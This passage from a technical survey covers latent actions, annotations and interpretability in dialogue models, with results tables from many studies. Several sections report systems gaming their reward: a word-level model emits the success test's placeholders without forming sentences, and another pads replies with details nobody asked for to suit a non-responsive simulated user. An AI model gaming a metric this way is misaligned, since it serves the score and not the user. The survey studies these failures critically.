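where t counts replies, j counts words within a reply, R is the later reward, and ∇ gives the direction in which to adjust the parameters. The first line has 120 terms in the example and the second has eight. The second also changes only the network that chooses z. The decoder stays fixed, so it should keep the phrasing it learned from people.

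Wen and colleagues used this approach in their Latent Intention Dialogue Model, the restaurant system with up to 100 intentions. A generated reply received a reward of +1 if it made the dialogue more successful than the human reply it replaced, and −1 if it made the dialogue less successful. It also received a bonus for wording similar to the human reply. With 100 intentions, success rose from 63.2% to 84.6%, while BLEU barely changed (24.2 to 24.0). Their comparison systems, which had no latent intentions, had success rates of 76.1% to 81.8%.

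The improvement almost disappeared when people held 200 conversations with each version. They rated 92.0% of dialogues successful before reward training and 93.0% after it, compared with 91.5% for a system with no latent variable. The latent variable made replies sound more natural (4.29 out of 5, against 4.08 without it), but reward training didn't improve naturalness further.

Wen and colleagues blame the automatic test. It takes the user's turns from an existing transcript, so the user can't respond to what the system says. The safest strategy is to provide as much information as possible early, in case a later turn depends on it. After reward training, the system gave a restaurant's address and phone number before the user asked for them.

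### What rewards do to language

Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, compared the two kinds of reward training directly. Their method, LaRL, typically uses ten latent variables with twenty values each. On MultiWOZ, the results were:

| Model | Success | BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level, before rewards | 61.0% | 18.9 | 3.98 |
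| Word-level, after rewards | 79.1% | 1.4 | 17.11 |
| Latent actions, before rewards | 57.4% | 19.1 | 4.05 |
| Latent actions, after rewards | 79.2% | 12.8 | 5.22 |

Both methods reached the same success rate, but word-level rewards badly damaged the language. The training data replace names and numbers with placeholders, and the success test checks for the right placeholders. The word-level model learned to produce them whether or not they formed a sentence. One of its replies contains the placeholder for a train's ID four times. The latent-action model answered the same user with the train's departure and arrival times and offered to book it. Its BLEU score still fell by a third, so keeping the decoder fixed only partly protected the language.

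The contrast was similar in a negotiation task, where two players divide a few books, hats and balls that are worth different amounts to each. The word-level model learned to keep insisting on the hat and ball until the simulated opponent gave in. Its average reward rose from 3.75 to 7.61, but the number of different replies it used in the test fell from 109 to 5. With latent actions, the reward rose from 2.65 to 7.27 and the number of different replies from 58 to 202. Zhao and colleagues report that this model used several strategies, including asking what the other player wanted.

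These are strong results for latent actions as a training tool. They don't show that a person could interpret the actions, because the LaRL experiments measure rewards and language but don't test what the actions mean.

### Making the code describe the reply

The design of LaRL gives a reason to doubt that its codes represent actions at all. Its best versions have no recognition network and predict z from the context even during training. This is meant to train the decoder on the same kind of z it will receive in conversation, but it also means that z never has to encode an actual reply.

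In *LAVA*, Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues (2020) suspected that such a variable represents the state of the conversation more than the action. They added a second task that needs no labels, training a VAE to reconstruct each reply, much as DI-VAE does, so that z has to describe the reply itself.

They tried three ways of using this task. One was to pre-train the latent variable and decoder on it, and another was to train on both tasks in alternation. The third and most successful was to keep the VAE's encoder as a guide while training the dialogue model to maximise

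E[ log p(x|z) ] − β KL( p(z|c) ‖ q(z|x) )

This resembles the ELBO, except that z is predicted from the context c and the penalty keeps that prediction close to q(z|x), the code the VAE assigns to the real reply. The weight β was 0.1.

After reward training, this version succeeded in 83.4% of MultiWOZ dialogues, compared with 78.2% for LaRL when Lubis and colleagues ran it. Replies written by people score 82.3% on the same test, so the system's higher score reflects the limits of the test more than the quality of the system. As in Wen and colleagues' experiment, the user's turns came from the corpus and did not respond to the system. Lubis and colleagues acknowledge this and say that real users still need to evaluate the system.

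To check whether the codes now described actions, they grouped the latent representations by human labels and calculated the Caliński–Harabasz index. The index compares the spread between groups with the spread within them, so a higher score means the groups are better separated.

| Model | Domain, before rewards | Domain, after rewards | Action, before rewards | Action, after rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
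| LaRL | 93.2 | 121.2 | 23.3 | 17.5 |
| LAVA, VAE as guide | 104.9 | 158.0 | 25.3 | 41.8 |

LaRL and LAVA separated actions about equally well before reward training. Afterwards, LaRL separated them less well than before, while LAVA improved. Reward training can therefore change how well a code matches human categories, and starting from a code shaped by replies seems to help.

Domains score much higher than actions in both models, as expected given their distinct vocabularies. The action labels also include the domain, so part of the action score reflects domain. A higher score does not guarantee a better system. The version of LAVA that alternated between tasks had the highest domain score, 247.9, but a lower success rate of 81.0%.

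The index measures agreement with labels, not control over the reply. Limited evidence on control comes from a single pair of replies. Lubis and colleagues moved step by step from the code for a reply offering a hotel room to the code for one confirming a taxi, generating a reply at each step. With LAVA, most of the replies in between were about booking, while with LaRL, some gave addresses and phone numbers instead. But one LAVA reply offered a room at a restaurant, so the model had not fully separated dialogue act from domain.

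### Continuous codes can work as well

LaRL and LAVA both did best with categorical variables. Zhao and colleagues suspected that with a continuous space, reward training can move into regions the decoder was never trained on. If that were unavoidable, designers would have a practical reason to choose categorical variables, which are also easier for people to inspect.

Vlastelica, Ernst and Szarvas, in *Taming Continuous Posteriors for Latent Variational Dialogue Policies* (2023), showed that it can be avoided. Their system, TCUP, uses a normally distributed latent variable and reached 95.9% success on MultiWOZ, compared with 93.5% for LAVA and 92.1% for a categorical version of TCUP. The evaluation setup differs from LaRL's, so these figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones. BLEU was 10.3 for TCUP, 10.8 for LAVA and 14.3 for the categorical version.

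TCUP's reward training penalizes moving z far from its prior distribution. It also reuses earlier successful replies so that the policy can still produce them. Without such measures, even with a fixed decoder, the policy could reach a very high success rate with a BLEU score of almost 0, and the clusters for domains and actions became hard to separate. A name that fitted a region of the latent space before reward training might therefore not fit it afterwards.

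The safeguards did not prevent every bad reply. In one published example, a user asks for "just the address" of an attraction, and TCUP gives the phone number, the address and then the phone number again.

The results suggest that a good dialogue policy doesn't require a categorical variable. They don't show that less readable codes perform better, because the study did not measure readability. TCUP's variable is continuous, but its representations still separated domains and actions well by the same index that Lubis and colleagues used (329 and 79 after reward training). Vlastelica and colleagues caution against comparing these numbers directly with those for categorical codes.

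### Latent actions in large models

Researchers have since applied the idea to much larger models. CoLA (2025) introduced latent actions into reward training for large language models. *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* (Li, Lang and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to chat models that also take images as input.

Their system chooses one of 128 codes for every token. During training, one network is given the next token and assigns it a code, and a second reconstructs the token from the code and the text so far. A third, the policy, learns to predict the code without being given the token. Reward training then adjusts only the policy, which chooses from 128 codes instead of about 152,000 tokens. Another language model judged the replies in role-playing and personalised conversations, and scored this method about 4% higher on average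 than rewarding tokens directly. The method also produced more varied replies.

Li and colleagues state that the codes "lack interpretability" and that it is unclear which concepts they capture or how they relate to behaviour people would recognise. They leave a systematic test to future work. The design would make the codes hard to name anyway. Replies in these conversations average about 200 tokens, so each reply has about 200 codes, and no single code represents what the reply does. The second network also sees the text so far, so a code's meaning can change with the context.

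Altabaa and Lafferty tested their latent variable for stable meanings, as described earlier, but on reasoning tasks. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which also concerns reasoning, uses a VAE to learn latent tokens from written reasoning steps, then decodes the tokens back into text during reward training and rewards coherence. A person can read the decoded text, but only an intervention could establish that it describes what the token does.

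### Editing the learned states

When a feature is readable, a person can find and correct mistakes in it. Madan, Raghu and colleagues tried this in *Unsupervised Learning of Interpretable Dialog Models* (2020) with their Latent State Tracking Network. Their model learns from unlabelled conversations, whereas they note that Wen and colleagues' system still needed hand-annotated estimates of what the user wanted at each turn.

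After each user utterance, the network moves to one of up to 128 states. The new state z_i depends on the previous state and on what the user just said, x_i, and the reply y_i depends only on the new state:

p(z_i | z_{i−1}, x_i) · p(y_i | z_i)

The decoder receives only the state, so it cannot bypass it, whereas Hudeček and Dušek's decoder did so through attention. In use, the system picks the most probable state and gives that state's most probable reply. Changing the state therefore changes the reply by design, unless two states share the same reply. This also means the system cannot give more different replies than it has states.

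Madan and colleagues turned the trained model into a flow chart in which each state has a reply and each arrow shows the user utterances that lead to the next state. In conversations with a car assistant, one group of utterances contained "play music" and "turn on the radio". Other groups mixed different meanings, putting "play some jazz" with "i hate jazz" and "first" with "second please".

The states also had faults. In a 2019 version of the paper, Madan and colleagues report that several states produced "you are welcome". Another state covered both replies that gave only the time of an event and replies that gave the time and the date. Since the system always used the more probable reply, a user who asked for both would get only the time.

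A person can repair such faults directly. One state contained both "I'll turn off the lights for you" and "I'll turn off the wipers for you", so a driver who asked about the wipers would hear about the lights. The editors split it into two states. They also merged similar transitions, because a "thank you" should get the same answer wherever it occurs.

An annotator then judged whether replies suited their contexts, using 50 contexts from each of four sets of conversations. The first number in each cell is the share of suitable replies and the second is BLEU. The standard model is an encoder-decoder with no readable states.

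| Conversations | Standard model | Learned states | Edited states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 0.84 / 15.6 | 0.90 / 16.2 | 0.92 / 15.9 |
| Calendar | 0.80 / 17.9 | 0.80 / 15.9 | 0.88 / 17.3 |
| Navigation | 0.78 / 9.1 | 0.68 / 8.0 | 0.84 / 8.0 |
| Car assistant | 0.54 / 63.9 | 0.62 / 58.0 | 0.86 / 49.7 |

Editing raised the share of suitable replies on all four sets. For the car assistant it rose from 31 to 43 of the 50 contexts, but for weather it rose by only one reply. BLEU mostly fell, since an edited reply can suit the context without repeating the words in the transcript.

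This is more direct evidence than the success rates for LaRL or LAVA that readability can be useful, because the editors had to understand the states before they could correct them. But it comes from small, narrow domains, where a flow chart with a few dozen states can cover most of what people say. The edited system also benefited from extra human work, and Madan and colleagues did not compare it with a standard model given a similar amount of help, such as labels for some of its training conversations.

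## Do annotations make dialogue features more readable and more useful?

Annotations could help a dialogue model by tying its latent variables to categories that people already have names for, or by improving its replies. Researchers who add annotations often claim both benefits but mostly measure reply quality. To show that the annotations caused an improvement, they also need to train the same model on the same conversations without annotations. Otherwise, the improvement could come from extra data or a better model design.

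### Predicting the label as an extra task

One option is to leave the latent variable as it is and give the model a second task. In 2017, Zhao and colleagues did this with their knowledge-guided conditional VAE, which also has to predict the dialogue act of the reply, y. It maximises

E[ log p(x|z,c,y) ] + E[ log p(y|z,c) ] − KL( q(z|x,c,y) ‖ p(z|c) )

The added middle term is high when a small network can predict the act from the latent variable and the context. The decoder also receives the labelled act during training and the network's predicted act in conversation.

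The model was trained on Switchboard. A classifier with 77.3% accuracy had labelled about half of the conversations, which means many of the labels were wrong.

Zhao and colleagues compared this model with the same model without labels and with an encoder-decoder that has no latent variable. They collected several acceptable replies to each context. Precision measures how closely the generated replies match any acceptable reply, and recall measures how well they cover the whole set. BLEU runs from 0 to 1 here.

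| Measure | No latent variable | Latent variable, no labels | Latent variable and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 35.4 | 20.2 | 16.02 |
| BLEU precision | 0.226 | 0.223 | 0.262 |
| BLEU recall | 0.215 | 0.248 | 0.272 |
| Dialogue-act precision | 0.736 | 0.704 | 0.721 |
| Dialogue-act recall | 0.514 | 0.604 | 0.598 |

The labels improved the wording, but the replies covered the acceptable dialogue acts no better than before. That is surprising for a model that trains on dialogue acts. (The same imperfect classifier labelled the generated replies, so these scores inherit its mistakes.)

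The fall in perplexity from 20.2 to 16.02 is also less impressive than it looks. Zhao and colleagues report the KL penalty separately, which suggests that the perplexity measures how well the model reconstructs a reply from a z that already contains information about it. The penalty rose from 11.36 to 13.08 when they added labels. In the same units (natural logarithms), the fall in perplexity lowers the loss by about 0.23 per word, so the higher penalty would roughly cancel the reduction for a seven-word reply.

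The labelled model outputs a predicted dialogue act with each reply, which people can read. When a caller asks about recycling in Georgia, one sampled reply is "pardon" with the label "non-understand", and another is "yeah so" with the label "yes-answer". But the decoder also receives the 200 numbers of z, which can carry information missing from the label, a problem called concept leakage.

The evidence that z itself is readable is a t-SNE plot in which replies cluster by dialogue act and length. The caption doesn't identify the model, and no second plot compares training with and without labels. If the plot shows the labelled model, the clusters are unsurprising, because its recognition network receives the dialogue act as an input.

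The added term also does not force z to have a stable meaning. The network that predicts the act sees both z and the context, so the XOR code from the travel-booking example would satisfy the added term just as well as the readable code would.

### Making the label the value of the latent variable

Wu, Gung and colleagues (2023) wanted to train their system, DiactTOD, on several corpora whose act labels don't match, so they compute the latent variable, z, from the text of each label. They do this with sentence-BERT, a network that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. Two corpora might call the same act "request area" and "ask location", but the two vectors should be close together.

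A policy network reads the conversation and the database results, then predicts a vector ẑ. Training minimises ‖ẑ − z‖², the squared distance between this prediction and the vector for the real label. In use, the system has a table of vectors for every known combination of acts, and it selects the nearest:

z′ = argmin ‖z − ẑ‖, over all z in the table

If the nearest entry is "request price range", the decoder receives that entry's vector and might write "How much would you like to spend?" The selected action always has a name, which is not guaranteed in any self-supervised model.

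The reply might still not perform the selected act. Wu and colleagues didn't ask people to check this, but when they supplied the act that a person had actually performed, BLEU rose from 17.5 to 29.6 (out of 100), so the decoder clearly uses the act.

To test the value of labels, the researchers pre-trained the system on four labelled collections with about 666,000 utterances, on one unlabelled collection with about 356,000, or on both. When an utterance had no label, they used the reply's text instead. They then tested the system on MultiWOZ without training it on that corpus. The combined score below is BLEU plus the average of two task scores, inform (whether the system provides suitable information) and success.

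| Model | Sentence-BERT during pre-training | Unlabelled | Labelled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Trained further | 49.78 | 69.61 | 70.54 |
| Base | Kept fixed | 70.79 | 70.49 | 74.38 |
| Large | Trained further | 52.74 | 73.33 | 76.76 |
| Large | Kept fixed | 57.13 | 78.29 | 77.25 |

In the top row, labels appear to add 20 points, but in the second row the advantage disappears. This is possibly because sentence-BERT, when trained further on unlabelled replies, learns to pass their exact wording to the decoder. The decoder would then get little information from the vectors for short labels like "request area". Keeping sentence-BERT fixed prevents this. But the larger model did much better with labels either way, and even in the second row BLEU was only 0.59 without labels and 4.59 with them.

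So labels probably helped, but the comparison is not matched, because the labelled runs had nearly twice as many utterances, from different conversations. The unlabelled runs also relied on human categories, since at test time the system still chose from a table of acts that people had defined.

The system's best results also depend on hand-written rules, which the comparison above did not use. The rules remove entries from the table so that the system asks for or provides particular details. Wu and colleagues wrote them with the inform and success scores in mind and list this as a limitation.

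After training on MultiWOZ, the full system had a combined score of 104.4. Removing pre-training lowered the score to 103.0, and removing the rules as well lowered it to 100.4, so the rules accounted for more of the difference than pre-training. Without any training on MultiWOZ, the rules raised success from 55.4% to 71.4%, but BLEU fell from 6.6 to 4.2.

The rules do show a practical use for readable actions. A designer can forbid "say goodbye" before the user has an address, but can't write a sensible rule about value 7 without knowing what it does. However, the study used the rules for a benchmark and measured task success and how well act labels were predicted, not whether people could understand the system better.

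### A few labels and many unlabelled conversations

Labelling every conversation is expensive, so other studies combine labelled and unlabelled conversations. In *GALAXY*, He, Dai and colleagues (2021) pre-trained a dialogue model on 975,780 labelled utterances and 35 million unlabelled ones. They first had to merge the label schemes of eight corpora into a single list of 20 dialogue acts.

On labelled conversations, the model learns to predict the act of the next reply from the context. On unlabelled ones, it processes the same context twice, with different parts of the network randomly switched off, and learns to make its two act predictions agree. A gate gives less weight to contexts where the prediction is uncertain. A customer's request to return an item received a weight of 0.91, while "one word : justice." received 0.19.

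He and colleagues removed each of these two training terms in turn. The combined scores on MultiWOZ were:

| | No consistency term | Consistency term |
|---|---|---|
| No act labels in pre-training | 106.79 | 103.27 |
| Act labels in pre-training | 107.27 | 110.35 |

Labels alone raised the score by half a point and the consistency term alone lowered it by 3.5 points, but together they raised it by 3.6. A model can make its predictions agree perfectly by predicting the same thing for every context. He and colleagues saw this happen early in training, until the labels forced the model to distinguish between contexts. Posterior collapse has a similar cause, because an uninformative answer can satisfy the objective.

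This is a better control than the one in DiactTOD, because all four versions were pre-trained on the same conversations. However, they all used act labels in their final training on MultiWOZ, so the table shows the benefit of additional labels, not the benefit of having any.

Other ways of using the unlabelled conversations did worse than ignoring the labels during pre-training. Training on the model's own guessed labels scored 101.99, and a VAE scored 99.18. He et al. attribute the VAE's result to random latent variables being difficult to pre-train.

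Success was 67.4% with 5% of the MultiWOZ training dialogues, 75.0% with 10% and 85.3% with all of them. But the smaller sets had fewer conversations as well as fewer labels, so we can't tell from these figures how many labels a model needs.

Huang, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Dialogue Policy Learning via Stochastic Reward Estimation*, come closer to answering that because they remove labels but keep the conversations. Their method, Act-VRNN, uses the act labels people have provided and treats missing ones as latent variables. A network infers each missing act from the system's utterance and the labelled states of the conversation (what the user has asked for so far) before and after that utterance. If the state labels are missing too, the network uses the neighbouring system utterances instead.

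A variational recurrent network, the architecture Shi and colleagues used to find dialogue stages, then learns how acts follow one another in human conversations. The reward for an act is its log-probability under this model, so a system in training gets feedback after every turn instead of only at the end of the conversation.

| Dialogues with all labels | Labels on the remaining dialogues | Success |
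|---|---|---|
| 5% | States only | 72.7% |
| 10% | States only | 81.8% |
| 20% | States only | 86.7% |
| 10% | States on 10%, none on 80% | 76.3% |
| 10% | None | 72.4% |

Removing the state labels from the other 90% of dialogues hurt performance about as much as halving the number of fully labelled dialogues. A developer with a small budget might therefore do well to label states cheaply, perhaps from database logs, and label acts in only a few hundred conversations.

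Inferred labels can also reduce performance. GDPL, an earlier way of learning rewards, reached 53.2% success using only the 10% of dialogues that were fully labelled. When Huang and colleagues added inferred labels for the other dialogues, its success rate fell to 50.2%. Act-VRNN is less affected by wrong labels because it represents acts as vectors, so an inference that is wrong but close to the right act can still give a useful reward. When Huang and colleagues replaced the vectors with inferred labels, Act-VRNN's success rate fell from 72.4% to 67.1%.

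More labels helped the system choose better actions, but the study didn't measure readability and had no version without labels. The simulated users and the system exchanged dialogue acts instead of sentences, so every action already had a name, and more labels could not make the actions easier to read.

### Categories and descriptions as outside knowledge

A broad category can also shape a latent variable. Wang, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Conditional Variational Autoencoders (A-CVAE)*, start by dividing conversations into categories, such as positive, negative and no emotion. They train a separate conditional VAE on each category and record the normal distribution of its latent variable. They then train one model on all the conversations, with an extra penalty:

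λ KL( N(μ_k, σ_k²) ‖ q(z|x,c) )

Here k is the category of the conversation, and N(μ_k, σ_k²) is the distribution recorded for it. The penalty pulls the codes for positive conversations towards one region and the codes for negative ones towards another. In t-SNE plots, the categories are mixed together without the penalty and separated with it. This shows that the penalty worked as intended, but it is little evidence about whether people could interpret anything else in the variable's 200 numbers.

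This is one of the few studies with a score meant to measure interpretability. A classifier assigns a category to each generated reply and to the human reply in the same context, and the score is how often the two categories match.

| Model | DailyDialog acts | DailyDialog emotions | EmpatheticDialogues emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no latent variable | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Conditional VAE, no penalty | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
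| A-CVAE | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

The Transformer did best on both emotion tests, although it has no latent variable to interpret. The score measures whether a model's reply falls in the same emotion category as a person's, and a model can do this without any readable feature. A system with a perfectly readable emotion variable could still score badly if it answered cheerfully where the person was neutral.

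Even on this measure, A-CVAE and the conditional VAE performed almost equally. Wang and colleagues attribute this to an inaccurate classifier and the small number of emotion categories. Labels did seem to improve the wording slightly, as BLEU rose from 11.50 to 12.28 on DailyDialog with act labels and from 7.37 to 7.75 on EmpatheticDialogues.

In a later test, they replaced the recorded distributions with invented ones, spacing the categories by formula. In one setting, with the latent variable divided between shared features, acts and emotions, BLEU was 12.15 with the invented distributions and 12.30 with the recorded ones. So the benefit doesn't seem to depend on where the categories sit in the latent space, and a reader can't necessarily learn anything about a category from its position.

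Outside knowledge can also be written as sentences, which anyone can read. In *Language Modeling with Latent Situations*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2022) worked with text-adventure games and short stories, not dialogue. They described the current situation in sentences like "the chest is locked". Where they had not supplied a description, they treated it as a latent variable.

To fill in a missing description, the model proposes several that fit the text so far, then keeps the one that best combines fitting that text with predicting what comes next. The researchers train the model on the chosen descriptions and repeat the process. Each row below shows results for BART, a small language model, using 1,000 training examples.

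| Descriptions | Games: possible next actions | Stories: correct plausibility judgements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 36.5% |
| 500 supplied | 80.5% | 43.6% |
| 500 supplied, the rest inferred | 83.4% | 43.6% |
| 1,000 supplied | 81.5% | 43.0% |

The examples are the same in every row, so these are matched controls. The gains on stories are fairly clear. The differences on games are only slightly larger than the variation between runs, although adding inferred descriptions did about as well as adding 9,000 more examples without descriptions.

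More detail was not always better. When Li and colleagues described everything in the game world, the model did no better than with no descriptions (78.0% against 79.4%). It did best when they described only facts that the player already knew and that could affect the next action. Something similar may hold for dialogue, where an annotation scheme could record many facts about an utterance that don't affect the reply.

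The study measured coherence, not readability. The two can differ even when the latent variable is plain English, because a false description might still help to predict the next sentence. The BART version uses descriptions only in training and generates the next sentence directly from the earlier text, so there is no description for a person to check. A version that prompts GPT-3 does write a description first.

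### Labels written by language models

Language models now make it much cheaper to label every turn of a conversation. King and Flanigan (2024), in *Unsupervised End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialogue with LLMs*, used one to label MultiWOZ. They gave it only the unlabelled dialogues, a list of possible acts, and a specification of the services the system can call.

The method treats each label as a latent variable. For the reply "Sure, are you looking for a particular price range?", the model might propose both "request price range" and "inform price range". It then estimates how probable the actual reply is under each label, and should choose "request" here. These labels have names before training, unlike the values of z in a VAE, so nobody has to work out afterwards what they mean.

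A smaller language model trains on these labels, relabels the dialogues, and then serves as the basis for the dialogue system. King and Flanigan also trained the same kind of system on the labels that crowd workers had written for MultiWOZ:

| Source of labels | Inform | Success | BLEU | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 67.9 | 61.7 | 14.6 | 79.4 |
| Language model | 78.1 | 68.3 | 13.6 | 86.8 |

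The difference may arise because a single model applies the labels more consistently than many crowd workers do. Human labels can still be useful, since DiactTOD reached 104.4 with the help of human labels and rules. The system also still relied on human categories, because people wrote the specification and the list of acts, and the language model replaced them only in applying these to each turn.

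Machine-written labels are only useful to a reader if they mean what a person would take them to mean. *The StudyChat Dataset* (2025) tests this on conversations between students and ChatGPT, with 8 broad labels and 31 specific ones. On new utterances, a language model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another:

| Labels | Agreement between people (kappa) | Agreement between people and the model (kappa) |
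|---|---|---|
| 8 broad labels | 0.578 | 0.582 |
| 31 specific labels | 0.538 | 0.493 |

Agreement between people was only moderate, so the model matched people partly because they often disagreed. Agreement on the broad labels had reached 0.910 on an earlier set, after the researchers refined their scheme. The new utterances were more ambiguous, and more than one label could fit.

The labels also depend on which language model produces them. In *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of AI companions, Gemini-3-Flash labelled both what users were going through and how the chatbots responded. Its agreement with one of the researchers was 0.70, compared with 0.66 between two researchers. But switching to another language model changed three to five times as many labels as giving the same model four times as much of the conversation. A feature trained on one model's labels may therefore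 mean something slightly different from a feature trained on another's, even if both have the same name.

Developers can remove doubtful labels before training. *DICE* (2026), a study of AI tutoring, kept 20,477 of 25,121 annotated decisions after checking that they made sense, because errors in the action labels make it harder to learn a good policy. The researchers also merged or removed rare actions, leaving six. That should make the labels more reliable, but readers can no longer see the differences between the merged actions.

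### Higher scores don't show that features are readable

Labels can improve a system without making its features more readable. In GALAXY, they stopped the model from making the same prediction for every context, and in Act-VRNN they improved the rewards. Neither benefit requires a person to understand anything inside the model, so a higher task score is not evidence of readability.

Removing readable labels also doesn't necessarily make a system worse. *Evaluating and Enhancing Out-of-Domain Generalization of Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (Mosharrof, Fereidouni and Siddique, 2025) trained language models on conversations without labels for the state or act of each turn, and compared them with three older systems that use such labels. It scored each system by the percentage of its calls to outside services, such as a restaurant booking, in which every detail was correct.

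| Model | Turn labels | Schema-Guided Dialogue | KETOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best older system, built on GPT-2 | Yes | 20.4 | 36.2 |
| GPT-2 | No | 35.5 | 36.8 |
| FLAN-T5 | No | 65.9 | 77.3 |

With GPT-2 as the underlying model in each case, the version without turn labels performed much better on one corpus and about the same on the other. Mosharrof and colleagues suggest that the older systems' task is harder because they must generate the state and the act as well as the reply.

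The comparison isn't fully matched, because the new models also receive instructions, a description of the available services, and example service calls to learn from. These calls contain much of the information that state labels would. For example, a call to book a table for four at seven o'clock records what the user asked for. Still, the result weakens the argument that turn labels must be useful because they describe the conversation in human terms.

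The older systems give people more to read because they state an act before each reply. Mosharrof and colleagues acknowledge that their own models are black boxes, which makes mistakes hard to diagnose and correct. Their system still performed better on Schema-Guided Dialogue, despite being less readable.

In earlier results, too, readability and usefulness did not always improve together. Hudeček and Dušek's attention mechanism made the restaurant system more accurate but its codes less informative. Wu and colleagues' rules raised DiactTOD's success rate by 16 points without changing the names of its actions. LAVA's codes came to match human act labels more closely and its success rate rose, but the task that shaped the codes used no annotations.

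A direct test would train one model with labels and one without, on the same conversations, and have people name the features of both. None of the studies in this section did that. The knowledge-guided VAE and A-CVAE studies both had the right control, but the first had only a plot as evidence of readability, and the second used a score on which a model with no latent variable could do best. DiactTOD's actions are readable because people named them in advance, so a naming test would have revealed nothing new. People could still have checked whether the replies matched the names.

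## What can labels guarantee, and what can they miss?

Image researchers have tested the value of labels more directly than dialogue researchers have. They often use images whose underlying factors they know, so they can compare the disentanglement scores of models trained with and without labels. These scores don't show whether people could name the variables.

### How few labels are enough?

The impossibility theorem shows that data alone cannot guarantee disentanglement, so in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) tested how much a few labels would help. They trained more than 52,000 models on four image datasets, with labels for either 100 or 1,000 images. A hundred images made up between 0.01% and 0.5% of a dataset.

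Labels can help choose between finished models. The researchers trained VAEs without labels, 36 at a time, with different settings and random seeds, and used the labelled images only to pick the best one. With 100 labelled images, two of the three selection scores they tried ranked the models in much the same order as most of the test scores did on 10,000 images, which largely solved the earlier problem of identifying the good runs.

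The other way is to train on the labels, by adding a penalty to the VAE's objective:

−Σ [ s_i log σ(r_i) + (1 − s_i) log(1 − σ(r_i)) ]

Here s_i is the labelled value of factor i, scaled between 0 and 1. r_i is the model's value for its i-th latent variable, and σ maps it to the same range. The penalty is lowest when each latent variable follows its own labelled factor, so we know from the start which factor each variable is meant to represent.

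With 100 labelled images, training on the labels usually beat using them only for selection. The researchers also made the labels worse in three ways, to imitate someone labelling in a hurry:

| Labels | Trials in which training on the labels did better |
|---|---|
| Exact | 70.5% |
| Rounded to at most five values per factor | 64.8% |
| Each value has a 10% chance of being random | 67.5% |
| Only two factors labelled | 50.0% |

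Rough labels did little harm to either method. Missing factors did more harm, and Locatello and colleagues advise labelling many factors coarsely instead of a few precisely.

Labelling errors probably do more harm in dialogue. The classifier that labelled half of Switchboard probably didn't make its mistakes at random, since some dialogue acts are much easier to confuse than others. Random errors tend to cancel out, but if the classifier consistently confuses two acts, the model learns the wrong boundary between them.

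The penalty also works best for factors whose values have a natural order, such as size. When the researchers shuffled the order of the values, training on the labels usually did worse than selection. Dialogue acts such as "request" and "apologise" have no natural order, so they would need a different penalty.

### What labelling one factor guarantees

Fewer labels might be enough if people supplied weaker information, such as that two replies perform the same act, without naming the act. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) analyzes what such information can guarantee, and splits disentanglement into two properties.

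Suppose z1 is meant to represent the dialogue act. z1 is consistent if fixing it also fixes the act, even when the other latent variables change. It is restricted if changing it alone changes only the act. A disentangled variable has both properties.

Shu and colleagues considered three kinds of information about a factor: labels, pairs of examples that share its value, and pairs ranked by it (for example, which of two replies is more polite). They proved that a model that reproduces the data together with any of these will have a consistent variable for that factor, but that the same information doesn't guarantee a restricted one.

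In the travel-booking example, annotators label the act perfectly, and the model stores it as its first bit, b1. Nobody labels the topic, b2, so the model can use b1 XOR b2 as its second bit and fit the data as well as it would with b2. The first bit then predicts the act perfectly, but changing only that bit also changes the topic. For example, a restaurant request has the code (0, 0), and changing the first bit gives (1, 0), which is the code for hotel information.

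Shu and colleagues' proof uses a continuous version of this trick, in which the labelled factor is an angle and the model rotates two other factors by that angle. In both cases, a comparison with the labels gives a perfect score, and only an intervention reveals the problem.

Labelling the topic as well would rule out the scrambled code, because if the model has a consistent variable for every factor, all the variables are disentangled. Pairs that differ only in the act would also rule it out, by guaranteeing that z1 is restricted, but such pairs are rare in real transcripts.

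In practice, labelling one factor often gave both consistency and restrictiveness. The two were strongly correlated across 864 models trained on pictures of simple 3D scenes. Since the labels didn't guarantee this, Shu and colleagues attribute it to the models' biases and call the reason an open question. A developer who labels only dialogue acts is relying on the same unexplained tendency to get both properties.

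Transcripts supply some pairs without added annotation, as in Zhang and colleagues' topic and persona features. Two utterances by one speaker in one conversation share a persona, but they usually share a topic too, so the guarantee covers the two factors together. Adding pairs from the same speaker on different topics would isolate the persona, because the theory makes it possible to separate out the factors shared in both kinds of pair. The theory also assumes that every factor can be recovered from the example, but a reply of "yes" reveals very little about its topic or speaker.

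### Sending every decision through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model uses labels more strictly. One network predicts concepts that people have named, and a second makes the final prediction from those concepts alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tested this design on grading arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs, and on identifying 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour.

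The two networks can train separately, with the second training on the true concept labels, or jointly, with a weight λ that sets how much the concept labels matter relative to the final answer. The X-ray errors below are root mean square errors on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Model | X-ray grading error | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Bottleneck, trained jointly | 0.418 | 19.9% |
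| Bottleneck, trained separately | 0.435 | 24.0% |

So the concepts reduced accuracy somewhat on birds but not on X-rays. They also made the model easier to interpret. The bottlenecks got 3.1% to 3.4% of the bird attributes wrong, whereas linear probes on the standard network got 9.3% wrong.

A doctor who sees that the model has wrongly detected a bone spur can correct that concept, which changes the final grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. They note that testing how well doctors work with the model would require human studies.

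Named concepts also reduced errors when the background no longer indicated a bird's species. The researchers pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the joint bottleneck misidentified 48.2%.

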